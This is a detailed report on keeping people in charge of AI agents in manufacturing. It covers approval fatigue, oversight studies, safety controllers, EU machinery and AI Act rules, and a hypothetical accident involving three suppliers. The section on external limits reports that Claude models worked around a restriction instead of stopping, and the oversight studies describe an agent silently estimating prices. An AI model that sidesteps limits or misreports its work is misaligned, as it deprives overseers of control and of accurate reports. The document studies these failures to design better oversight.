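Whether approval keeps a person in charge also depends on the information in the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and computer files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through automatically, often because users had switched off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A foreman asked to approve "call method 14 on module 3" would have the same problem. "Stop using the left assembly module for this order" would be much easier to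 judge.

People may also need more options than yes or no when an agent asks for approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's agent software has a second kind of approval that lets the person change the values or add information before the action goes ahead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that choice, a foreman who refuses to send a housing to mill 4 because the mill has a chipped cutter may get the same request for the next housing a minute later.

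### How many approvals one person can handle

Suppose the agents on a line make 200 decisions an hour, and the rules require a person to check 5% of them, at 3 minutes each. Those 10 checks take 30 minutes, or half of one person's time. At 20%, the 40 checks take 120 minutes, and the plant needs two people checking full time.

Delays start well before requests fill one person's hour, because the requests do not arrive evenly. The table assumes that they arrive at random and that one person handles them in order.

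| Share sent to a person | Requests per hour | Checking time per hour | Average wait before checking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 9% | 18 | 54 minutes | 13.5 minutes |
| 20% | 40 | 120 minutes | Keeps growing |

At 9%, one person can still handle all the requests, but a machine waits nearly 15 minutes before that person starts on its request. At 20%, 40 requests arrive each hour and one person can clear only 20. To keep up, that person would have to spend 90 seconds on each, which may be enough to read a request but not to check the tool record behind it. Idle machines and a production target add to the pressure to approve faster. Doing so restores output immediately, while the harm appears only when a bad request is approved, so a manager may see nothing wrong for months.

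*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Perplexity and Anthropic, which both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and Microsoft, which argues for sending people only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome. Microsoft's approach seems sensible, but it makes human oversight only as good as the software that selects those actions.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how a reviewer's fatigue affects oversight of 125 actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer caught every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The reviewer's reliability then fell by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent the reviewer every action, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, it sent 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous actions got through. Both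 figures are high because the software was poor at sorting these deliberately difficult cases.

No people took part, and the result follows from the fatigue curve Turan assumed. Under that curve, someone who never recovers would reach the 20% floor after six and a half hours at 10 requests an hour, within a normal shift, and after little more than an hour and a half at 40 an hour. Real operators take breaks and may tire quite differently. A plant could test how its operators tire by occasionally inserting a request that should be refused, as airport security inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images. The software would have to cancel the action if the operator approved it.

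### Experiments with people who oversee agents

The 2026 studies of people overseeing agents covered software work such as coding, web searches and email, and none took place in a factory. They are a reasonable guide to how well people judge an agent's proposals on a screen, but not to what a machinist would notice on the shop floor.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of errands and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

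| Who decided | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant approved or denied every action | 34 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant | 44 | 53.9% |
| The participant set rules beforehand for four kinds of action | 35 | 39.6% |

The session lasted about 11 minutes, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why people who checked every action approved four in ten of the unrequested ones. Another group set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the request came. More surprisingly, they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan cannot say why they were more lenient than the first group, and recruited some of them separately, which weakens the comparison. All three groups reported a high sense of control.

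An engineer who writes rules for a factory agent would probably do better than these participants, since setting limits is part of the job. But a rule that requires the agent to ask a person helps only if the person answers well.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants worked with the agent to compare an aquarium's annual passes with daily tickets, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. The agent often could not find a child's price and estimated it instead, and half of the people affected did not notice.

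The third study compared the usual record of the agent's steps with a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants who correctly rejected an answer did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the usual record, which is not a meaningful difference with so few people. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the display's green check marks contributed. A factory that buys a clearer screen for its supervisors should therefore test whether they catch more errors, because their confidence could be misleading.

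### Limits enforced outside the agent

An ordinary program between the agent and the machines can reject commands without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. It might block a spindle speed above 8,000 revolutions a minute, or a fourth attempt at the same move. Limits written into the agent's instructions are less reliable because the agent may not follow them. Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites and had mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

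Some limits are simple ranges, but many depend on the machine's current state. For example, opening a tank's inlet valve is safe when the tank is half full but not when it is 96% full. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) tested whether language models could judge such cases, using 15 commands for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. Each command was paired with one safe and one unsafe machine state, and a model scored a point only if it judged both correctly.

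A model given only the command receives the same text in both cases, so it can get both right only by chance, however capable it is. Without the machine's state, none of four models scored more than 1 out of 15. With the rules and the state, they scored 13, 11, 4 and 0. These were small models, far weaker than the best of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model would achieve. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 right, but the same rules had also defined the correct answers. Its score confirms that it had the information it needed, but not that the rules would keep a real plant safe.

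The study also shows how a poor filter can score well. Across a wider set of 50 cases, one model that saw only the commands refused everything, which would have stopped all production. It was still right 66% of the time because two-thirds of the cases were unsafe.

Taukoor and colleagues note that the spray-coating system described by Hofmann and colleagues had no safety check between the language model and the controller, although its designers said one could be added. *From Detection to Action* proposes a fuller check for process plants. Before a recovery plan runs, fixed software compares it with the interlocks and operating limits and tests whether the equipment could physically carry it out. The system also records how it reached its decision.

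External limits don't stop a command that is permitted but wrong. When GPT-5 raised a motor's speed by 10 instead of lowering it, the new speed could easily have been within range. Limits also need updating as the plant changes, and they depend on accurate readings, because a check that relies on a dirty sensor will keep allowing the wrong command. A check made before a movement starts can be out of date half a second later if someone steps through the light curtain, so protecting people requires a device that keeps checking during the movement.

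### Safety controllers and performance levels

A safety controller is a separate computer, or a separately certified part of one, that carries out safety functions. It reads emergency-stop buttons, gate switches and light curtains, and when necessary it cuts power to the motors or holds them to a safe speed. The agent should not be able to change the safety controller's program or settings. If the agent orders a robot to move while the robot's gate is open, the command may reach the robot's ordinary controller, but the safety controller will have cut power to the motors.

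ISO 13849, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it could keep the function from working when needed, for example if a relay sticks and the motors keep their power after a safety gate opens.

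| Performance level | Probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Average time between dangerous failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | About 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | About 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | About 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in a hundred million to 1 in ten million | About 1,140 to 11,400 years |

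Engineers choose the level a function needs based on how badly the machine could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could get out of the way. A robot that could crush a person usually calls for level d or e. A plant with 100 functions at the weaker end of level d could average almost one dangerous failure a year. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can only cause an injury if someone is in danger before the fault is found.

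To show that a design reaches its level, engineers start with data on how often its parts fail. They then consider whether a second channel still works if the first fails, how many faults the system's own tests detect, and whether one cause could disable both channels. For example, a gate may have two switches connected to two processors. If one switch sticks, the processors get different readings and stop the machine. The software must follow a written specification, and engineers test whether it does.

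A language model does not fit this method. A manufacturer can measure how quickly relays wear out, but a model can give a wrong answer while its hardware works, and its error rate depends on the situation. A second copy of the model is a poor backup because it may make the same mistake. Engineers also lack a full specification to test against, since nobody can list every situation in which the model might be used. Xia puts safety assurance first among the open research problems, partly because of the models' random behaviour.

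Testing alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a model has a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours, a plant would need about three million hours without one, or some 340 years on one line. Simulating a thousand lines at once would shorten this to about four months, but the result would be valid only if the simulations contained the same rare situations as the real plant, in the same proportions. The plant would have to repeat the test each time the model was updated.

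Keeping the model out of the safety function avoids the problem, but the function still depends on its designers' assumptions. For example, they may have placed a light curtain far enough from a robot for the arm to stop before anyone could reach it. If an agent later gives that robot a much heavier part, the arm may take longer to stop, and someone could reach it while it is still moving. The agent's permitted loads and speeds therefore have to stay within the values the designers used.

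A safety controller prevents injury but does not catch bad products or bad schedules. It would let an agent drill 500 housings in the wrong place, or make a week's worth of parts for a cancelled order.

### Pausing for a remote operator

Some systems stop when they reach a problem they cannot handle and call a person, who may be far away. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (Kaarlela, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such robot, which takes apart batteries from electric vehicles. If a corroded or broken screw keeps it from removing a part, the robot pauses until a remote operator attends to the problem. The operator works through a virtual- or augmented-reality display and can hand the job back to the robot partway through.

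Operators first dismantle each unfamiliar type of battery by remote control, and the system stores the sequence so that the robot can repeat it on its own. As at Toyota, people do the job themselves before a machine does. Bainbridge's warning applies here, because operators get less practice as the robot becomes able to handle more types.

The pause is important because remote control is slow. In the researchers' systems, a signal's round trip took 563 milliseconds on average and ranged from 431 milliseconds to 1.6 seconds. An arm moving at a cautious 25 centimetres a second travels 40 centimetres in 1.6 seconds. A remote operator cannot stop it in time to avoid a collision, so a separate safety monitor enforces speed limits and distances from people at all times.

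Kaarlela and colleagues compare the handover with an established method in control engineering, in which a capable but unproven controller runs a machine until the machine nears a state from which a simpler, proven controller could no longer recover it. In their version, a person replaces the proven controller, and they acknowledge that safety depends on how fast that person responds. A ten-minute delay is usually only a nuisance when dismantling a battery, but even ten seconds may be too long for a furnace or a moving web of plastic film.

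A robot asks for help only if it detects a problem. The battery system's camera software found 96.5% of the connectors in tests. If each battery had 20 connectors and the misses were independent, the software would find all of them in only about half the batteries. Some missed connectors might stop the robot later, when a part does not come loose, but by then the robot may have damaged something. The proposed design also requires each action to show measurable progress and reach a defined end state before the next one begins. With an independent sensor, this check could also catch a conveyor that reports a move when the plate has not moved.

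The researchers have tested battery disassembly, machining and robotic polishing separately but never together as one factory. They have no results yet on how many robots one remote operator could serve, or how long a robot would wait if several needed help at once. Anyone on site must still cut and lock off a paused robot's power before approaching it, because someone in another city may be about to move it.

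### Programs that an engineer approves beforehand

If an agent writes a program before production starts, the checking can take a day instead of three minutes. Software simulates the program, an engineer reads and approves it, and the controller runs it unchanged. As with ladder logic, the engineer can work out beforehand how the line will respond to the cases in the program. To detect later changes, the controller can calculate a checksum, a short number that changes if the program does, and block any version whose checksum does not match that of the approved program.

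*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) applies much of this to machines that process flexible material as it moves from one roll to another. Language models design the controllers offline, and any change they propose must pass a simulation before it reaches the machine.

A simulation catches the errors it can reproduce, such as two arms that collide or a conveyor that never starts. But a simulated sensor normally stays clean, so a program that would fail with a dirty one may pass. The engineer has to look for what is missing as well as what is wrong. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) reports that PLC code from models as advanced as GPT-4 often failed to compile and lacked safety components. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models write much better code. Missing safety components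 are more worrying than failures to compile, because code that does not compile never runs.

Engineers may also rely too much on tests. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers set limits beforehand, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. They found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

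Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, show the danger of relying on passing tests alone. They made 500 changes to software that altered its documented behaviour but still passed all the existing tests. In a factory, a program might pass every simulation while measuring hole depth from the machine table instead of the surface of the part, if all the simulated parts have the same thickness.

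However, a fixed program cannot adapt to unexpected problems. If a whole magazine of blocks is defective, the line has to stop, or the agent has to write a new program and wait for approval. This delay matters little for a part that the plant makes for months, but a workshop that changes products several times a day would spend much more of its time waiting for the engineer.

### Erlangen and NVIDIA's blueprint

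Siemens uses a related arrangement for production planning at its electronics factory in Erlangen. According to Siemens, when an order arrives, an agent generates several production scenarios and shows planners how each would affect the plant's targets. A digital twin of the whole factory tests the proposals before anyone implements them, and Леви reports that a person makes the final decision.

This puts the planner in the loop, with more time to decide than an operator who approves single machine actions. But the agent still decides which scenarios the planner sees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A planner could guard against this by sketching a plan for some orders before seeing the agent's, then comparing the two.

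The agents at Erlangen use NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, a reference design for adding a "factory manager agent" to a plant's existing systems. NVIDIA (2026), which sells the computing hardware and software involved, described the blueprint in a November blog post. Developers connect their data and tools, set up specialist agents, and define which decisions an operator must review.

The post illustrates this with a line that assembles circuit boards. According to an AI-generated summary that NVIDIA publishes with the post, when an inspection machine flags a board, one agent inspects it again, another arranges for a robot to take it to rework, and a third investigates the cause and produces a report with evidence and a recommended correction. Someone still has to act on the recommendation, so the correction is the clearest step left for people, along with the repair if the plant does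 its rework by hand.

The blueprint leaves developers to decide how much oversight a plant will have. They might require approval for every change to a machine setting, or for none. NVIDIA also says that factory manager agents can find gaps in an AI model's accuracy, retrain the model and put it back into production. If that model inspects the boards, this changes the test the boards must pass. A plant would be wise to require approval for that step, even though it moves no machinery. NVIDIA's account gives no figures for how often operators catch the agents' mistakes.

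### Logs for later review

A log lets people look for mistakes without delaying any machine. For each decision, it should record the machine states the agent received, the skills available to the agent, the one it chose and the result. The result should come from an independent sensor where possible. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant believed an agent's log that listed three items added to an online shopping cart, but the cart held only two. A conveyor fault that raised no error would leave the same kind of false entry.

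Logs are most useful for problems that build up slowly, such as a mill that never wins work or an agent that tends to choose a worn cutter. They cannot undo a bad cut. They also help only if somebody reads them, and at 200 decisions an hour, an eight-hour shift produces 1,600 entries.

Suppose a supervisor checks a random 5% of the agent's 1,600 decisions in a shift, at 3 minutes each. The 80 checks take four hours, the same as approving 5% of the decisions in advance, but they can wait until the supervisor has time. If 1% of the agent's decisions are bad, the shift contains 16 of them, and the sample has about a 56% chance of including at least one. The supervisor would therefore probably find a recurring fault within a few days, but would most likely miss a single disastrous decision.

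Software that directs the supervisor to the most important entries is not yet dependable. Sun and colleagues gave eight language models the records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The models had to pick out the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it. Even with a method that organised the records for the models, the best scores on the three measures were between 0.52 and 0.61 out of 1. A supervisor who read only the entries such a model selected would miss many decisions that users later objected to, so some checks should remain random.

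## Legal duties and safety standards, 2006 to 2028

A plant can choose how to check its agents' decisions, but machine safety law requires some protections. In the European Union, that law changes in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2009 | The 2006 Machinery Directive begins to apply |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces it |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to certain listed uses, including some in managing workers |
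| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in other regulated products, and matching safeguards for machinery are due |

### The 2006 Machinery Directive

Under Directive 2006/42/EC, manufacturers assess a machine's risks before they sell it, design it to meet a list of safety requirements, and attach the CE mark to declare that it complies. A press does much the same thing throughout its working life, so one assessment can cover all of it. The directive also treats a line of linked machines as a single machine, and requires stop controls to halt related equipment too if leaving it running could be dangerous.

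Assessing a machine before it is sold works less well if the machine changes afterwards. The recitals (introductory explanations) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) describe newer machines that can "learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous. They cite a 2020 European Commission report that found gaps in the directive's coverage of artificial intelligence and robotics.

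The new Regulation does not apply to machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before 20 January 2027. Dealers may still sell those machines, so many factories will have machines under both sets of rules for years.

### Control systems that change themselves

Under the Regulation, the risk assessment must include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the "intended evolution" of a machine's "self-evolving behaviour or logic". It must also cover interactions between machines that are "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". When machines allocate work among themselves, somebody must therefore assess the combination as well as each machine.

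The European Union adds specific requirements for self-evolving control systems that operate with some autonomy. They must not make a machine "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function in such a system, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. For control systems in general, a log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available for five years. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

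Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority gives reasons for asking. This rule does not give supervisors the right to see them to find out why a robot behaved strangely.

Some of the Regulation's ergonomic rules could help that supervisor more. Manufacturers must reduce operators' stress and fatigue by, among other things, avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is close to the work that Bainbridge criticised in 1983. Where relevant, they must also design self-evolving machines so that each one tells operators "what it is going to do and why", which could help a foreman understand why a gear housing went to the far mill.

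The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the term covers only machines that keep learning after they are sold. It would then exclude a language-model agent whose model stays fixed, even though the agent can choose a sequence of actions that nobody foresaw. On a broad reading, any behaviour a system learned from data could count. Intertek (2025), a testing company, says the term has caused considerable debate and reaches much further than many technologists might assume. A manufacturer who adopts the narrow reading takes a legal risk until the authorities or courts settle the question.

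Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but they must involve an independent body in assessing components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". That body can examine a sample of the product, approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system, or check each unit. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, the compulsory check covers only the learning system.

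A camera that uses machine learning to detect people and stops a robot when they appear would probably need this check. An agent that assigns housings to mills would not, because it performs no safety function. Its decisions can still send a moving cart to where someone is working, so the interlocks and guards have to be adequate for any route it might choose.

### Supervisors of mobile robots

For mobile robots, the Regulation introduces a "supervisor", a person responsible for machinery that travels and works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such machinery must have a supervisory function that sends the supervisor information remotely. The function must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention.

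The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These actions must be available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Someone who steers a stuck robot by video counts as a driver, and different rules apply. For instance, a remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time.

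If the supervisory function is switched off, the machine "shall not be able to operate". The Regulation defines supervision as "non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch the machine all the time. It also sets no limit on the number of robots per supervisor. A manufacturer could supply excellent alerts for eleven carts, and the plant could still leave one person to deal with six that stop at once. The requirement for an accurate view may have more effect, because a fleet screen that shows a cart's position from 30 seconds ago would be hard to defend as accurate.

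### Article 14 and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, deals with oversight more directly. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, decide not to use it, and override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override.

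This covers four of the five requirements for oversight: information, understanding, authority and a means of intervention. The fifth, time, is covered less explicitly. Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no minimum time for a person to react.

Many factory agents would never have come under Article 14. Under the Act's product rules, AI in a machine is high-risk only if it meets both of two conditions: it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and the product needs an independent assessment. An agent that only schedules jobs does not meet them. But if it assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour or traits, it falls under a separate list of high-risk uses, whose rules start on 2 December 2027.

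The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Members of the European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). For high-risk AI in Section B products, "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply", apart from some rules on supervised testing. Article 14 therefore no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

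In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected". The parts listed include the section that contains Article 14 and the articles on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

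The list omits Article 26, which obliges the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. There is a reason for the omission, since the Machinery Regulation governs products and not how employers staff a shift. Other EU law already requires employers to assess risks and train workers. But a manufacturer could still supply a good override and the plant could assign it to someone who isn't allowed to use it.

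### Double regulation and missing safeguards

The person-detecting camera best illustrates the argument for the move. Its manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, whose rules overlap and might conflict. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need a separate assessment under each. It says the legislators aim to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo considers the AI Act too demanding but objects that the Omnibus is largely cosmetic, a way of buying time.

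In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation say they think the move puts workers at risk. They imagine a forklift with an AI braking system that fails to recognise a person. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record to show the driver or a safety representative what went wrong. They point out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. Machinery now has to wait for replacement rules whose content nobody knows, which they call a "two-year limbo".

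The phrase somewhat overstates what workers have lost. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, so those rules would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed under the AI Act. The Machinery Regulation will apply in the meantime, and if the forklift's braking software counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer has to make it record its safety decisions. But this would not help the driver in the example, because only the authorities can demand that record under the Regulation.

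Ståhl and Romani's claim about uncertainty is better supported. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act and will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The trade unionists reply that "standards cannot replace the law". Most of those standards are also still missing. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

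The timetable is also tight. Parliament and the member states' governments have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by two more. To be sure of meeting the August 2028 deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the rules by about the start of April. Manufacturers would then have four months to change designs that may have taken years to develop. The unions' demand for an early timetable with milestones would therefore help manufacturers too.

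### Standards for machines that work together

The law sets aims, such as stopping related equipment, and technical standards give engineers ways to achieve them. Standards are generally voluntary, but in the EU a machine that follows a standard listed in the Official Journal for the Machinery Regulation is presumed to meet the requirements which that standard covers.

ISO 11161 deals with integrated manufacturing systems. ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a page about the final draft of a new edition, explains that the 2007 edition covers two or more connected machines but leaves the safety of each machine to other standards. The system therefore needs its own assessment even if every machine in it is safe. According to ISO's catalogue summary of the 2007 edition (ISO, 2007), engineers document who the integrator, user and supplier are, and mark out "task zones" where people inspect, maintain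 or set up equipment. They also plan how to rescue anyone trapped.

Engineers define a span of control for each control device, which is the part of the system that the device affects. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), an earlier draft of the new edition, also covers the boundaries between zones and how machines restart. Engineers can draw the spans on a floor plan for a line with fixed conveyors, but if carts move between zones, the engineers also have to decide which span a cart belongs to at each point on its route.

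ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and its second is for whoever builds a robot into a cell. The 2025 revision specifies the required safety functions in more detail, adds guidance on robots that share space with people, and addresses cyberattacks that could affect safety. It treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, because an arm that moves gently can still injure someone if it is holding a blade. Driverless trucks have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, so a robot cell that these trucks enter needs both.

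ISO 13850 covers emergency stops. One button may act on part of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. The Machinery Regulation requires the emergency stop to work in every operating mode and calls it "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Releasing the button must not restart anything; it may only make a restart possible.

### One stop button and a shared fleet

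Suppose a fleet of twelve carts serves four cells. In one cell, a robot arm loads castings into a mill from a docked cart with powered rollers on top. A worker sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the rollers and hits the emergency stop on the fence. The table shows a reasonable span of control for that button.

| Equipment | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mill and robot arm | They stop, and the gripper stays closed | Either could injure someone, and so could a dropped casting |
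| Rollers on the docked cart | They stop | They are pulling in the sleeve |
| Wheels of the docked cart | They stay still | The cart could drag the trapped person |
| A cart approaching the cell | It stops outside | It could hit someone or deliver the part that lets the arm start |
| Carts serving the other three cells | They keep moving | Stopping them helps nobody here and could block the way for rescuers |

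A button that stopped everything would be easier to design, but workers might hesitate to press it if they knew it would halt four cells. A button that stops too little is more dangerous. If the cell and the carts come from different suppliers, the button may stop only the cell's own equipment and leave the rollers running.

The approaching cart is the hardest to stop. If it travels at 1.2 metres a second, the stop message takes one second to arrive, and the brakes then need 0.9 metres, the cart covers 2.1 metres after the worker presses the stop button. If the wireless message is lost, the cart doesn't stop. A safer design makes the cart wait at a boundary outside the cell unless it is receiving a continuous "safe to enter" signal over a safety-rated link. The signal ends when the worker presses the button or the link breaks.

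The law is clearer about stopping the rollers than about stopping the wheels. The rollers are related equipment whose continued operation is dangerous, so the button must be able to stop them. But the Regulation's chapter on mobile machinery exempts the "travelling function" from the general rules on stopping. Carts must instead drive in an enclosed area, detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. A scanner may not detect a sleeve caught above it, so whoever combines the cart and the cell still has to deal with that risk, even though a supplier might argue that a cart with a good scanner needs no connection to the cell's button.

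When someone releases the button after the rescue, the carts outside should stay where they are until a person has checked the cell and deliberately restarted it. The software that assigns jobs also needs the cell's status, or it will keep sending castings there and fill the aisle.

### Rules in the United States and China

In the United States, employers bear the main federal duties for workplace safety, and no government body has to approve an industrial robot before it is sold. OSHA's lockout standard of 1989 covers servicing and maintenance where a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Before the work begins, employees shut the machine down, disconnect it from its energy sources, attach their locks, release any stored energy and check that the machine cannot start. The employer must inspect the procedure at least once a year.

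The standard doesn't accept push buttons and selector switches as ways of isolating energy, so pressing an emergency stop isn't lockout. It exempts minor adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if the employer provides other effective protection. The worker killed at Ajin was trying to clear a sensor, a task that might seem to qualify for the exemption when it is done several times a shift.

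OSHA has no standard specifically for industrial robots. For hazards that its standards don't cover, it can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. This could be difficult for an accident caused by an unusual combination of agents' decisions, at least the first time it happens. The American version of ISO 10218 could help show that an industry already recognised a particular danger.

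China's "AI+ Manufacturing" action plan aims to deploy 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, according to Zhang. This target measures adoption, not how many operators will be able to stop the agents. Workers' protection comes from a more general law, the Work Safety Law, as amended in 2021. It lets workers stop work or leave when they discover an emergency that directly threatens their safety, and forbids employers to cut their pay for doing so. On paper, this resembles the permission Toyota gives workers to stop the line by pulling a cord, but it covers only danger to people. It is also of little use if workers get no warning of danger before a robot arm moves.

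### A harmful reroute by agents from three suppliers

Suppose a European plant buys a language-model planner from one company, bidding agents for its machines from a second, and carts with a fleet controller from a third. One night in 2029, a mill breaks down. The planner moves the mill's castings to cell 5, whose bidding agent accepts them because the cell is idle, and the fleet controller sends a cart to deliver them. But a technician has stepped into cell 5 through the cart opening to wipe a sensor, without locking out the robot. The casting's arrival meets the last condition for the arm to start, and the arm strikes the technician even though all three products have worked as specified.

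The cart supplier had to assess the risks of its carts. The two software suppliers probably had no duties under the Machinery Regulation, because planning software with no safety function is neither machinery nor a safety component. The main duty to foresee the accident fell on whoever combined the equipment into one system and is therefore the manufacturer of the whole. That is the integrator if one sold the plant a finished line, or the plant itself if it combined the machines for its own use.

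That manufacturer could not simply blame the technician for skipping the lock. The risk assessment has to include misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and people have been stepping into robot cells to wipe sensors for decades. It was enough to foresee that a cart could arrive while someone was inside, without predicting the planner's exact decision, and to fit the opening with a device that lets carts through but stops the arm when a person enters.

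The answer is less certain if the plant added the planner years after the line was built. Someone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on a manufacturer's duties. But a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A plant that sees no new risk in the planner will conclude that the change isn't substantial and may never do the assessment that would have revealed the risk. As an employer, it would still have to assess the danger. In the United States, OSHA would also look first at the employer, and lockout would probably be the central issue.

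A person near cell 5 had to be able to stop the arm and any dangerous equipment connected to it, and the fleet supervisor had to be able to stop the cart. But no rule clearly required a way to pause the rerouting, because the planner was not a high-risk system under the AI Act's product rules. A plant would be wise to provide one anyway, so that a technician can block all new deliveries to a cell before going in to lock it out.

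The required records would also leave a gap. The manufacturer must keep the technical documentation for ten years, and the safety system's software versions and interventions must be traceable for five. None of this explains why the cart came to cell 5, since the agents' offers and messages were not safety decisions. An investigator would need a record like this one:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
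| 2:04:10 | Planner | Mill 3 has failed, castings reassigned to cell 5 |
| 2:04:12 | Bidding agent | Cell 5 is idle and accepts |
| 2:05:40 | Fleet controller | Cart 7 docks at cell 5 |
| 2:05:41 | Cell 5's PLC | Casting present, arm starts |

The log entries come from four systems, so their clocks have to be synchronized. If the fleet controller's clock runs three seconds fast, it will log the cart as docking at 2:05:43, two seconds after the arm started. The investigator might then rule out the cart as the cause.

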